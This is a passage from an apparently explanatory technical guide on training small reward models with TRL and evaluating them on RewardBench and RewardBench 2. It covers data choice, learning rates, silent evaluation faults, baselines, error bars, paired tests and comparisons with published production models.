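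All of these models have at least 7 billion parameters. The advantage of an Instruct checkpoint probably carries over to a model a tenth of that size, but these experiments don't test it. Stanford forbids Instruct checkpoints so that its class competition is fair. Students without such a rule should normally start from an Instruct checkpoint, and those who plan to train a policy should also consider which model family the policy comes from.

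### How small a reward model can be

A small reward model can score well on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B is the best reward model under 4 billion parameters in the RewardBench 2 paper's table of leading models. It scores 74.7, ahead of the 72.8 that Malik and colleagues got from an 8B model. A related 4B model built on Qwen3 scores 75.5. The 3B model is strong on Focus (96.0) and Safety (93.1) but weak on Precise Instruction Following (45.6).

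In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained reward models a tenth of that size, with 150 and 400 million parameters, starting from the encoder ModernBERT. In Qwen and Llama, each token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token. An encoder uses the text on both sides and is trained to fill in blanks.

Pan tried three ways to turn this into a reward model. The conventional one puts a classification layer on a summary of the hidden states, and another labels every token as belonging to a chosen or rejected answer. Neither worked well. The third did much better. It puts an instruction and both answers into one text that ends with "The better option is choice" and a blank, which the model fills with 0 or 1.

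Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, each for one epoch with batches of 256 pairs. She kept some of the lower layers frozen to preserve the encoder's existing language ability. The reasoning specialists also used DoRA, a method that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to them. Pan did not test these choices separately, so it's unclear how much each one contributed.

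| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Three 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| One 400M model for everything | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant's older 400M model | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |

These scores are from the first RewardBench, with Chat and Chat Hard merged, so the mean is not the official overall score. The top row covers three specialist models, and choosing the right one requires knowing the type of prompt in advance. The relevant figure for a student with a single general model is 75.6. Pan tried averaging the specialists' weights to get one good model, but the result did not do well across all domains.

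A bigger obstacle to comparison, which Pan acknowledges, is that her models read both answers at once, while the official evaluation scores each answer alone. This could matter a lot for Reasoning, where the working and buggy programs often differ by a token or two. A model that reads both programs can find where they differ and judge only that part, while a model that reads one at a time has to find the bug without the other for reference. The OpenAssistant model reads one answer at a time and has about the same number of parameters, but its score of 38.5 also reflects different training data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the format.

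The format also produces a choice, not a score. Picking the best of 16 answers would take a knockout tournament with 15 comparisons, and PPO would need some way to turn choices into rewards. A student who wants to compare their model with ordinary reward models should use a single-output layer, even if it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Chat was the specialists' weakest category. Pan suspects that the larger models benefit from their earlier training on conversations, and the 400M model's Chat score did rise to 83.9 when it was given an epoch of such training first.

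### Choosing preference data

UltraFeedback is a sensible default for a first run. It covers many kinds of request, and TRL's example downloads a version already arranged into pairs of chosen and rejected answers. HH-RLHF is larger, and people chose the preferred answers, but it concentrates on helpfulness and harmlessness. RewardBench's Prior Sets also contain Anthropic helpfulness data, so a good score there after training on HH-RLHF would show little about how the model handles unfamiliar data.

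Malik and colleagues compared two other collections. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs, in which GPT-4o judged answers from many models. The Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs that its developers selected from existing datasets to do well on reward-model benchmarks. The figures below average the best results from five post-trained base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Domain | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Both |
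|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 36.1 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Math | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| Focus | 73.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Ties | 57.6 | 59.9 | 70.3 |
| Overall | 64.2 | 66.6 | 70.3 |

The Tulu mix is 11 points better on Factuality, and the Skywork mix is 15 points better on Focus and 7 on Safety. Combining them gives the best overall score for every base model, although the combination scores slightly lower than the Skywork mix on Safety and Focus. Math scores hardly change on average, but Skywork data helped the Qwen-based model and hurt all three Tulu-based ones.

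A student who can train on only one mix should therefore choose based on what the reward model is for. The Tulu mix is better for a reward model meant to catch false statements, even though its overall score is lower. Skywork may do well on Focus partly because it was selected for benchmarks, since Focus resembles RewardBench's Chat Hard category.

Malik and colleagues found that training on a subset of either data mix lowered performance, so a run on 10,000 pairs is useful for finding bugs but probably understates how well the recipe can perform.

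Whatever the source of the training data, the student should check that its prompts don't also appear in the benchmark. If they do, a high score may partly reflect memorization. Pan used a decontaminated version of the Skywork data, from which the overlapping prompts had been removed.

### Holding out pairs

The next step is to set some pairs aside before training. If the dataset has several pairs per prompt, all the pairs for a given prompt should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a reward model trained on five of the six pairs from a ranking of four answers will already have trained on both answers in the sixth.

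At an accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way with 1,000 held-out pairs and about 1.6 with 3,000. A student comparing several learning rates needs two held-out sets, one for choosing the best run and one for reporting its accuracy, because the best run's accuracy on the pairs used to choose it will be slightly too high.

RewardBench scores should not guide these choices. If a student picks the learning rate that gives the highest benchmark score, that score is no longer an unbiased test of the reward model.

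### Training with TRL

TRL's `RewardTrainer` adds the single-output layer and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. Its example needs only a few extra lines to hold out pairs and set the main options:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset
from trl import RewardConfig, RewardTrainer

data = load_dataset("trl-lib/ultrafeedback_binarized", split="train")
data = data.train_test_split(test_size=0.05, seed=0)

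trainer = RewardTrainer(
    model="Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B",
    args=RewardConfig(
        output_dir="student-rm",
        learning_rate=3e-5,
        num_train_epochs=1,
        max_length=2048,
        center_rewards_coefficient=0.01,
    ),
    train_dataset=data["train"],
    eval_dataset=data["test"],
)
trainer.train()
print(trainer.evaluate())
trainer.save_model("student-rm")
```

Qwen3-0.6B is the post-trained version, despite the plain name. The split here is random, which is fine for data with one pair per prompt.

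The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, deserves the most attention. Malik and colleagues tried three values, and the table shows the average RewardBench 2 scores from their sweep over epochs.

| Base model and data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
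| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork mix | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tulu mix | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

At the highest rate, every extra epoch made the reward model worse. At the two lower rates, a second epoch added about 3 points on the Tulu mix, and a third added nothing. The gains in the last two rows are about as large as the difference between repeated runs, so they might be due to chance. Developers have usually trained reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting, but eight of the 18 best models that Malik and colleagues list were trained for two.

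The domain headings in the paper's version of this table appear to be in the wrong order. For example, the run that averages 63.5 has a score of 74.3 under Chat in that table, but under Factuality elsewhere in the paper. This doesn't affect the averages.

A 0.6B model will probably need a higher learning rate than an 8B one. Pan's best runs used between 0.000015 and 0.000094, TRL's default is 0.0001, and some HSE students used 0.0003. The student can try 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001 on a subset of the data and choose by held-out accuracy, which takes little compute. The student should also set the number of epochs explicitly, because the general training settings that TRL builds on default to three.

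By default, TRL also silently discards any pair in which either answer exceeds `max_length`, normally 1,024 tokens. The reward model then never trains on long answers, although the benchmark includes some. The script above doubles the limit, which uses more memory. The centering coefficient adds a small penalty that keeps the average score near zero. This makes the scores easier to read without affecting how the model can learn to rank answers from the Bradley-Terry loss.

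If the model doesn't fit in memory, the usual remedy is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. The student also has to set `modules_to_save=["score"]` so that LoRA trains and saves the new output layer. TRL recommends a learning rate of about 0.001 with LoRA. Some memory errors aren't the student's fault. Illaitar ran out of memory even with a batch size of one, and waited three days for Google Colab's support team before the job would run. As far as Illaitar could tell, another job had already filled the GPU.

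The loss is the first thing to check during training. It should start near 0.69, its value when the model scores both responses equally, and then fall. If it doesn't, the most likely cause is the data. Stanford CS 224R tells students that most errors come from badly constructed datasets and advises testing the loading code on a small instance first. Reading ten formatted pairs exactly as the model receives them will catch many of these errors.

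### Why high held-out accuracy can mislead

The HSE homework shows that a reward model's final accuracy may reveal little. In bikmish's *llm-course-hw2-reward-model*, a student trained the last three layers and the output layer of SmolLM-135M-Instruct on 9,796 pairs and reports 89.2% accuracy on 1,088 held-out pairs. This is far above the low seventies that InstructGPT's reward models reached, and with a sample this large, the margin of error is below 2 points.

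*Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) built its dataset by giving Llama 3 models each question under two system prompts, one asking for a conversational, human-like reply and the other for a formal, impersonal one. The conversational reply became the chosen answer and the formal one the rejected answer, so a reward model can do very well by detecting which prompt produced the text, even if it can't tell whether either answer is right.

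That seems to be roughly what bikmish's model learned. The card lists a bonus of 1.2 for casual or emotional language and 0.8 for follow-up questions, with penalties of 1.5 for formality and 2.1 for generic disclaimers. This is a success for the homework, because training a policy to sound human requires a reward model that scores human-sounding answers higher.

xiryss's *Model Card for llm-course-hw2-reward-model*, by another student using the same data, gives two scored answers. In the first, the assistant explains that it is an AI and has no hobbies, and scores 1.51. In the second, it claims a talent for puns that always surprises its friends, with two emojis, and scores 8.70. The prompts differ, so the gap between the scores is not strictly meaningful, but the direction fits the training data. The higher-scoring answer is also false, because the model has no friends to surprise.

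The final training loss on that card is 0.0275, which corresponds to about 97% confidence in the chosen answer on a typical pair. Ordinary human preferences are too noisy to produce a loss this low. If the best possible prediction for each pair were right 73% of the time, about the rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another, the average loss on new pairs could not fall below 0.58. A loss near zero after one epoch suggests that some very simple difference separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

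An even purer case is narinzar's *reward-model-from-scratch*, a DistilBERT reward model trained on 1,158 synthetic pairs. It gets all 289 held-out pairs right, but a program had labelled the longer and more polite answer in each pair as chosen, and narinzar says the perfect score reflects this rule. The model's probabilities are also well calibrated, with an average error below one percentage point. This calibration was measured only on pairs that follow the same rule, so it doesn't show that the model would be reliable on other pairs.

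Holding out pairs tests whether the model has memorized individual examples. The held-out pairs come from the same prompts, answer-writing models and labelling rule as the training pairs, so a shortcut that works on the training pairs also works on them. On a benchmark, the same shortcut may not help, or may lower the score. The two programs in each of RewardBench's code pairs look alike, so a preference for casual language would score about 50%. In Safety, about two-thirds of the chosen answers are refusals or other harmless replies, and many of these resemble the disclaimers that bikmish's model penalizes. A reward model that marked down all these refusals and harmless replies would score about 34% on Safety, whatever its held-out accuracy.

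If a student accidentally swaps the chosen and rejected columns before splitting the data, the mistake can go unnoticed, because the held-out pairs are swapped too and the held-out accuracy looks normal. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on flipped preferences, and the worst of them scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below chance.

A student can catch some of these problems before running the benchmark. One check is to try a trivial rule on the held-out pairs, such as always choosing the longer answer or the one with more exclamation marks. If the rule gets 85% and the reward model gets 89%, most of the reward model's accuracy may come from the same cue. Another check is to test the reward model on a few hundred pairs from a different dataset, for example HH-RLHF after training on UltraFeedback. Accuracy normally drops because the labels follow different standards,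 but a drop to 50% is a bad sign.

The reported numbers should also be consistent with one another. Alongside 89.2% accuracy, bikmish reports an average score margin of 4.77 ± 1.32. If 1.32 were the standard deviation across pairs and the margins were roughly normal, almost no pair would have a negative margin and the accuracy would exceed 99.9%. Either the ± means something else or one of the figures is wrong. Saving the scores for every held-out pair, not just the summary, would let readers find out which.

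## Running the benchmark and reading the result

A student who has trained and saved a reward model can score it with the same public code that produced the published results. The code loads the model, formats each prompt and answer as a conversation, scores every answer separately, compares the scores within each item and averages the outcomes. Running it takes a few commands, but checking that the scores are valid and working out how much of the result could be chance takes longer.

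### Running the scripts

The repository for AI2's *RewardBench* (2023) contains the code for both versions of the benchmark. After downloading it and installing PyTorch, the student runs these commands from its main folder:

```bash
pip install -e .
rewardbench --model=student-rm --batch_size=8
python scripts/run_v2.py --model=student-rm
```

Here `student-rm` is the folder that the training script saved. The second command runs the four main categories of the original RewardBench, and the third runs RewardBench 2. Prior Sets need a separate run of `scripts/run_rm.py` with `--pref_sets`.

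The script first loads the language model with its single-output layer. It then applies the model's chat template, which turns a conversation into one string with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. By default, the `rewardbench` command takes the template from the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Some older models require a named template, such as `--chat_template=oasst_pythia` for OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter model.

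Next, the model scores each answer separately, together with the prompt. The script compares the scores, and then the function `calculate_scores_per_section` combines the subset results using the official weights. The option `--push_results_to_hub` uploads the score and outcome for every item to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These results are worth saving from the first run because most of the checks below need them.

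Before trusting a score, the student should run a published model through the same installation and check that it reproduces the published score. AI2 also provides a tiny model, `natolambert/gpt2-dummy-rm`, for checking that the code runs. Published scores can differ between versions. The repository's example of combining subset scores uses Beaver 7B, a model that scores how harmful an answer is. Those subset scores give 46.7 for Reasoning, but Lambert and colleagues report 54.8 for the same model.

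Running RewardBench 2 on an 8B model should take about 8 minutes on an Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU. This estimate assumes about 9,000 answers of 500 tokens each, two operations per parameter per token, and a modest 150 trillion operations per second. A 0.6B model needs less than a tenth of the computation. Lambert and colleagues report about 12 hours per model for the original benchmark on older A100 GPUs, but they tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the figure may include the much larger Prior Sets. If a small model takes hours, it's probably running on the CPU.

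### What a DPO model needs

To score a DPO model by its implicit reward, the student also has to supply the reference model, which is normally the checkpoint where DPO training started:

```bash
rewardbench --model=student-dpo --ref_model=student-sft
```

Keeping both models in memory takes more space, but the student can avoid this by computing one model's log-probabilities first and the other's afterwards.

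Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models without the reference model, using only the answer's log-probability under the policy. All 14 models' average scores fell, by 4.5 to 18 points. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct fell the most, from 82.2 to 64.2. Safety dropped for every model, in one case by 48.7 points, while Reasoning mostly stayed level or rose. Three Qwen models gained 25 to 36 points on Chat, so a good score in one category doesn't mean the setup is right.

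Using the wrong reference model can be even worse. When Lambert and colleagues tried a similar model with a different base, accuracy fell to roughly chance. Some developers don't say which reference model they used, which makes their DPO models hard to score reliably.

### Faults that produce a plausible score

Many mistakes at this stage don't cause an error message.

| Fault | What the student sees | How to check |
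|---|---|---|
| Wrong chat template | Lower accuracy than in training, across most subsets | Print a formatted text and compare it with a training example |
| Truncated answers | Exactly equal scores, mostly on long items | Count equal scores, then raise the length limit |
| Score read at a padding token | Scores that change with the batch size | Score 50 texts one at a time and compare |
| Output layer missing from the saved files | Accuracy near chance, with different scores each time the model loads | Look for a warning about newly initialized weights |
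| Reversed sign | Accuracy well below chance, even on easy subsets | Multiply the scores by −1 and compare again |

The student can test for several of these faults at once by running the benchmark code on the pairs they held out during training:

```bash
rewardbench --model=student-rm --dataset=heldout.jsonl --load_json
```

The result should match the accuracy the training script printed, to within a few pairs. Both runs use the same model and the same pairs, so a larger gap, such as 74% from the training script and 61% from this command, must come from how the code loads the model, formats the text or reads the score.

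A small difference between the training and benchmark templates can change the score because the output layer computes it from the hidden state at the final token. If every training text ended with an end-of-sequence token, which marks where a text stops, and the benchmark texts don't, the score comes from a position the output layer wasn't trained on. The change list for AI2's *RewardBench* includes a fix for a bug with this token, so experienced developers make mistakes with it too.

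Truncation does the most damage when two answers begin the same way, as in RewardBench's code pairs. If the cut-off comes before the bug, the model receives two identical texts and gives them the same score. The original benchmark counts this tie as a loss. The student should therefore check the length limit in their version of the script, because it may be shorter than the limit used in training.

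Rounding can also produce equal scores. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose neighbouring values are about 0.03 apart between 4 and 8, and 0.5 apart between 64 and 128. Two nearly identical programs can easily get the same score. Rescoring the tied pairs in 32-bit precision shows whether rounding caused the ties.

Padding is filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long. The model should ignore it and take the score from the last real token, but this fails if the model's settings and the tokenizer specify different padding tokens. A text's score then depends on which other texts are in its batch. 16-bit arithmetic normally causes differences in the second or third decimal place, but not a change from 1.2 to −0.7.

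A cost model gives harmful answers higher numbers, so its output must be negated before it can serve as a reward, and this step is easy to miss. To tell a reversed sign from a real weakness, the student can check the model's score on the 100 easiest Chat pairs, where most working reward models score above 90%. A score of 8% there suggests a reversed sign or swapped training labels.

Lambert and colleagues found that few reward models produce scores that follow a bell curve, and even fewer produce scores centered on zero, so an odd-looking histogram isn't evidence of a fault.

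### Two baselines

The student should also run a random scorer and a scorer that always prefers the longer answer. Both take only a few lines of code.

The random scorer should score near the chance level, and it shows how much luck alone can change a result. On the 160 Precise Instruction Following items in RewardBench 2, 19 out of 20 random scorers would score between about 18% and 32%, so a student's model that scores 30% there hasn't clearly beaten chance.

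Students who write their own comparison code should also test it with a scorer that returns 0 for every answer. On the original RewardBench, this scorer should get 0%, because the chosen answer never scores strictly higher. If it gets 100%, the code probably breaks ties in favor of the first answer, which is always the chosen one.

The length scorer tests for a common shortcut, preferring longer answers. Earlier research had linked longer answers to higher rewards, so Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench with chosen answers that are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. If they succeeded, the length scorer should do no better than chance overall, though it could still do well on particular subsets. Refusals are usually short, so it would probably fail on harmful requests, where the refusal is the right answer, and do well on harmless ones.

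To see whether their own model relies on length, the student can divide the pairs into those where the chosen answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then calculate accuracy for each group. A model that gets 90% when the chosen answer is longer and 55% when it is shorter probably relies on length. This comparison works best within one subset, because length and difficulty both vary between subsets.

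### How much of a score is chance

Lambert and colleagues didn't report error bars, but a student can calculate them from the published accuracies. For an accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 8B model that Malik and colleagues released as allenai/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 scores 72.8 on RewardBench 2. It gets 71 of 160 Precise Instruction Following items right, or 44.4%, with a standard error of 3.9 points.

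| Domain | Items | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.3 | 2.0 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 44.4 | 3.9 |
| Math | 183 | 61.7 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 450 | 89.6 | 1.4 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.7 | 1.3 |
| Ties | 102 | 76.4 | 4.2 |

The overall score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so its standard error is one sixth of the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 1.2 points. The standard error for Ties is approximate because the Ties score isn't a simple proportion.

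A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 70.4 to 75.2. Five other models in the paper's table of leading models score in that range. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small domains: Precise Instruction Following, Math and Ties contain 24% of the items but account for about 86% of the variance of the overall score. Adding another 500 Focus items would therefore hardly narrow the interval.

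These errors show how much the score might have changed if Ai2 had picked different items of the same kind. Running the same model again on the same items should give almost the same score, but that doesn't mean the score is precise. The errors also leave out random variation in training, which changed the overall score by about a point between otherwise identical runs by Malik and colleagues.

The formula understates the standard error for the code pairs in the original RewardBench. The 984 pairs cover only 164 problems, each in six languages, and a model that misses a bug in Java may well miss it in JavaScript. At 80% accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points for 984 independent pairs. If a model gave the same result in all six languages for every problem, the true figure would be 3.1 points. The real value lies between the two, so the student should treat each problem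 as one unit when estimating the error.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models can differ in quality even if their intervals overlap, because both answered the same items. Both are likely to get a difficult item wrong, and only the items that exactly one model gets right help show which is better.

Suppose a student's model gets 64 of the 160 Precise Instruction Following items right and the published 8B model gets 71, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. If the models had answered separate sets of items, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.5 points, and the student could not conclude that either model is better. The table shows two ways these totals could arise when both models answer the same items.

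| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 44 |
| Only the published model right | 8 | 27 |
| Only the student's model right | 1 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 88 | 69 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.8 points | 4.3 points |
| p-value | 0.04 | about 0.4 |

McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong results, calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be, in either direction, if each disagreement were a coin toss. In Case A, the published model wins eight of nine disagreements. The probability is 0.04, so there's some evidence that the published model is better. In Case B, it wins 27 of 47, which could easily be luck. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which case applies.

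For an average over several domains, the student can use a paired bootstrap. It repeatedly draws items at random from each domain, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the difference between the models' averages, using the same draw for both.

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def paired_interval(student, published, draws=10_000):
    # Each input maps a domain to its item results (1 = right, 0 = wrong).
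    # Both models must list the items in the same order.
    total = np.zeros(draws)
    for domain in student:
        gap = (np.asarray(student[domain], dtype=float)
               - np.asarray(published[domain], dtype=float))
        picks = rng.integers(0, len(gap), size=(draws, len(gap)))
        total += gap[picks].mean(axis=1)
    return np.percentile(100 * total / len(student), [2.5, 97.5])
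```

If the resulting interval excludes zero, the difference is probably not due to the choice of items. The function works for the five domains that use ordinary accuracy. Ties needs its own scoring rule, so the student can leave it out and report it separately.

A paired test needs both models' results on each item. For the original RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues released their models' scores for every text, so the student may not have to run the published model.

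The four main categories of RewardBench contain 23 subsets. If the student tests each subset separately at the usual 5% level, they will find about one false difference on average, even if the two models are equally good on all of them. The student should decide which subsets matter before looking at the results.

### Why the subset scores matter

Two reward models can have almost the same category score but behave very differently. Lambert and colleagues report Safety scores of 83.9 for Tülu 2 70B and 82.6 for StableLM 2 12B Chat, but the models' subset results differ widely on harmless requests.

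| Model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 82.0 | 89.0 | 85.7 | 90.4 | 70.6 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 93.0 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 78.7 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 | 90.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 | 37.5 |

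StableLM and Tülu have nearly equal category scores, but their subset scores differ. StableLM beats Tülu on all four subsets where the model should prefer a refusal or another harmless reply, but scores 33.6 points lower on harmless requests that only sound dangerous. Tülu's subset scores therefore look much more suitable for an assistant that helps people write crime novels.

One subset isn't enough either, since ArmoRM and Qwen tie on dangerous requests. ArmoRM's score on harmless requests shows that it can mostly tell the two kinds apart, whereas Qwen's high score on dangerous ones may largely reflect a preference for refusals. UltraRM tends to prefer answers that comply.

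Lambert and colleagues attribute results like UltraRM's to training that focuses on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. A preference for long answers could produce a similar pattern. A student who sees this pattern in their own model should compare its subset scores with the length baseline's before choosing an explanation.

A reward model can score high on Chat and still strongly prefer the wrong answer on Chat Hard. The last three columns below come from Chat Hard's adversarial pairs.

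| Model | Chat | Ordinary LLMBar pairs | Similar instruction | Similar instruction by GPT-4 | Unhelpful reply by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 95.8 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 25.0 | 51.1 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 95.8 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 17.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 |

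Zephyr gets 95.8% on Chat but ranks only 16 of 92 pairs correctly when the wrong answer responds to a similar instruction written by GPT-4. Random scoring would average 46 correct, with a standard error of about 5, so this isn't bad luck. The model must be responding to something the wrong answers have in common, such as their style. By contrast, Tülu's 51.1% on the unhelpful replies is 24 of 47 pairs, which is what random scoring would give.

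The category score doesn't show this either. Starling and Tülu 2 13B have Chat Hard scores of 57.2 and 58.3, but Starling scores 40 points lower on the first kind of similar instruction and 25 points higher on the unhelpful replies. Qwen scores higher than the other four on that first kind, despite its low Chat score.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model is. A model is well calibrated if its Bradley-Terry probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a student's model gives its preferred answer a probability of about 95% on 200 pairs but is right on only 140 of them, or 70%. The model is badly overconfident on those pairs. Halving all its scores would make it less confident without changing its accuracy. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tend to be better calibrated, though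 not always. A student who has saved the scores can check calibration by grouping pairs by predicted probability and calculating the accuracy in each group.

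## Comparing a student's model with production reward models

A "production" reward model can be an open model that a developer used in a published training run, a commercial chat model prompted to act as a judge, or a company's private model. Outsiders can score the first two kinds themselves, but for private models they depend on what the company publishes.

### What developers use and disclose

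*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Nvidia trained policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training ran in stages, and the source of the reward changed from stage to stage. For general helpfulness, the team used a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters, built on Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct. They chose it mainly by its score on the original RewardBench, which was 95.2. For maths, a program compared the policy's final answer with a known one. For code, the reward came from running the policy's program.

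Nvidia kept maths and competitive programming prompts out of the stage that used the reward model, because it trusted automatic checks more for those prompts. In an early experiment that left the maths prompts in, the policy's score on a maths competition test fell by 2%. But automatic checks can miss poor quality. If a prompt asks for a summary within 300 words, a program that only counts words gives full marks to a terrible summary of 200 words. Nvidia therefore used its reward model where a program could not judge the response, although a quarter of the RewardBench score comes from maths and code.

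Other developers have a language model write its judgment. Contextual AI's LMUnit models, for example, check an answer against a set of written criteria. This takes more computation than producing a scalar score. Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that an 8B scalar model needs about as much computation per answer as a language model needs to generate one token, while a reasoning model acting as a judge may write thousands of tokens. Training can require scoring many answers. Nvidia's helpfulness stage ran for about 800 steps, with eight answers per prompt and batches of 128. If the batch size counts prompts, the reward model scored roughly 820,000 answers.

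Frontier laboratories disclose much less about their reward models. OpenAI published accuracy figures for the InstructGPT reward models in 2022, but nobody outside the company can reproduce them because it kept the models and the labelled comparisons private. The Google and Anthropic entries in the RewardBench 2 paper's table of leading models are Gemini and Claude, prompted to act as judges, so their scores don't show how good the reward models used to train them are. Developers that release a model's weights don't always explain how they trained it, either. In December 2025, Wang, Lee and colleagues noted that DeepSeek had disclosed hardly any technical details of how it built DeepSeek-V3.1.

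The highest-scoring open reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, released in July 2025 and described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They are the obvious targets for a student, but a high score doesn't make them production models in the strict sense. Someone who wants to compare a student's model with one that helped train a released policy should use Nvidia's 72B model and the original RewardBench.

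### The published scores

When Ai2 launched RewardBench 2 in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the leaders, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025). Skywork's 8B model overtook it within weeks. The table below combines the Skywork results with those of Malik and colleagues. Malik and colleagues' table includes the Skywork models, so it dates from July 2025 or later. The table below also has one January 2026 entry from Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)*, a third-party tracker, which needs checking against the original paper.

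| Model | Type | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Source of the RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Scalar, 8B | 97.8 | 86.5 | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar, 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge with written criteria, 72B | – | 82.1 | Malik and colleagues, July 2025 or later |
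| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chat model as judge | – | 79.5 | Malik and colleagues, July 2025 or later |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar, 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat model as judge | – | 77.7 | Malik and colleagues, July 2025 or later |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar, 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | Malik and colleagues, July 2025 or later |
| Claude Opus 4 | Chat model as judge | – | 76.5 | Malik and colleagues, July 2025 or later |
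| CE-RM-4B | Rates one answer at a time, 4B | – | 76.3 | Wizwand, January 2026 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | Scalar, 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar, 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | Scalar, 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 |
| GPT-4o | Chat model as judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 |
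| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | Scalar, 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | Scalar, 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | Liu and colleagues, July 2025 |

The scores in the RewardBench column come from Liu and colleagues and leave out Prior Sets, so a student should compare them with their own model's mean over the four main categories.

For most students, the most useful row is the last one, because the 0.6B Skywork model has the same size and family as the Qwen3-0.6B model in the TRL example. A difference in score therefore comes mainly from the data and the training. A student who gets 50 on RewardBench 2 with this base knows that another 11 points are possible without a larger model. Some of the Skywork model's domain scores are surprisingly good, such as 71.6% on Math, slightly more than the 3B model built on Llama, but it gets only 34.0 on Ties.

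The chat models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show how a current one would do. The same judge's score also depends on the version and the prompt. Malik and colleagues report 77.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues report 77.2 for a preview version, and Wizwand lists 75.9. Wizwand leaves out the Skywork models, so CE-RM-4B's first place there is weak evidence that it leads overall.

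The best models can still improve their scores on Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2. A measurement database at Stanford, which has results on the benchmark from 188 models and other subjects, lists it as not saturated and AI2's original RewardBench as saturated.

### The data behind Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and ordinary base models, but they handled the data differently. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, then focused on working out which labels to trust.

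They started from a small, carefully checked set of pairs and went through the same cycle eight times, which brought the total to about one million:

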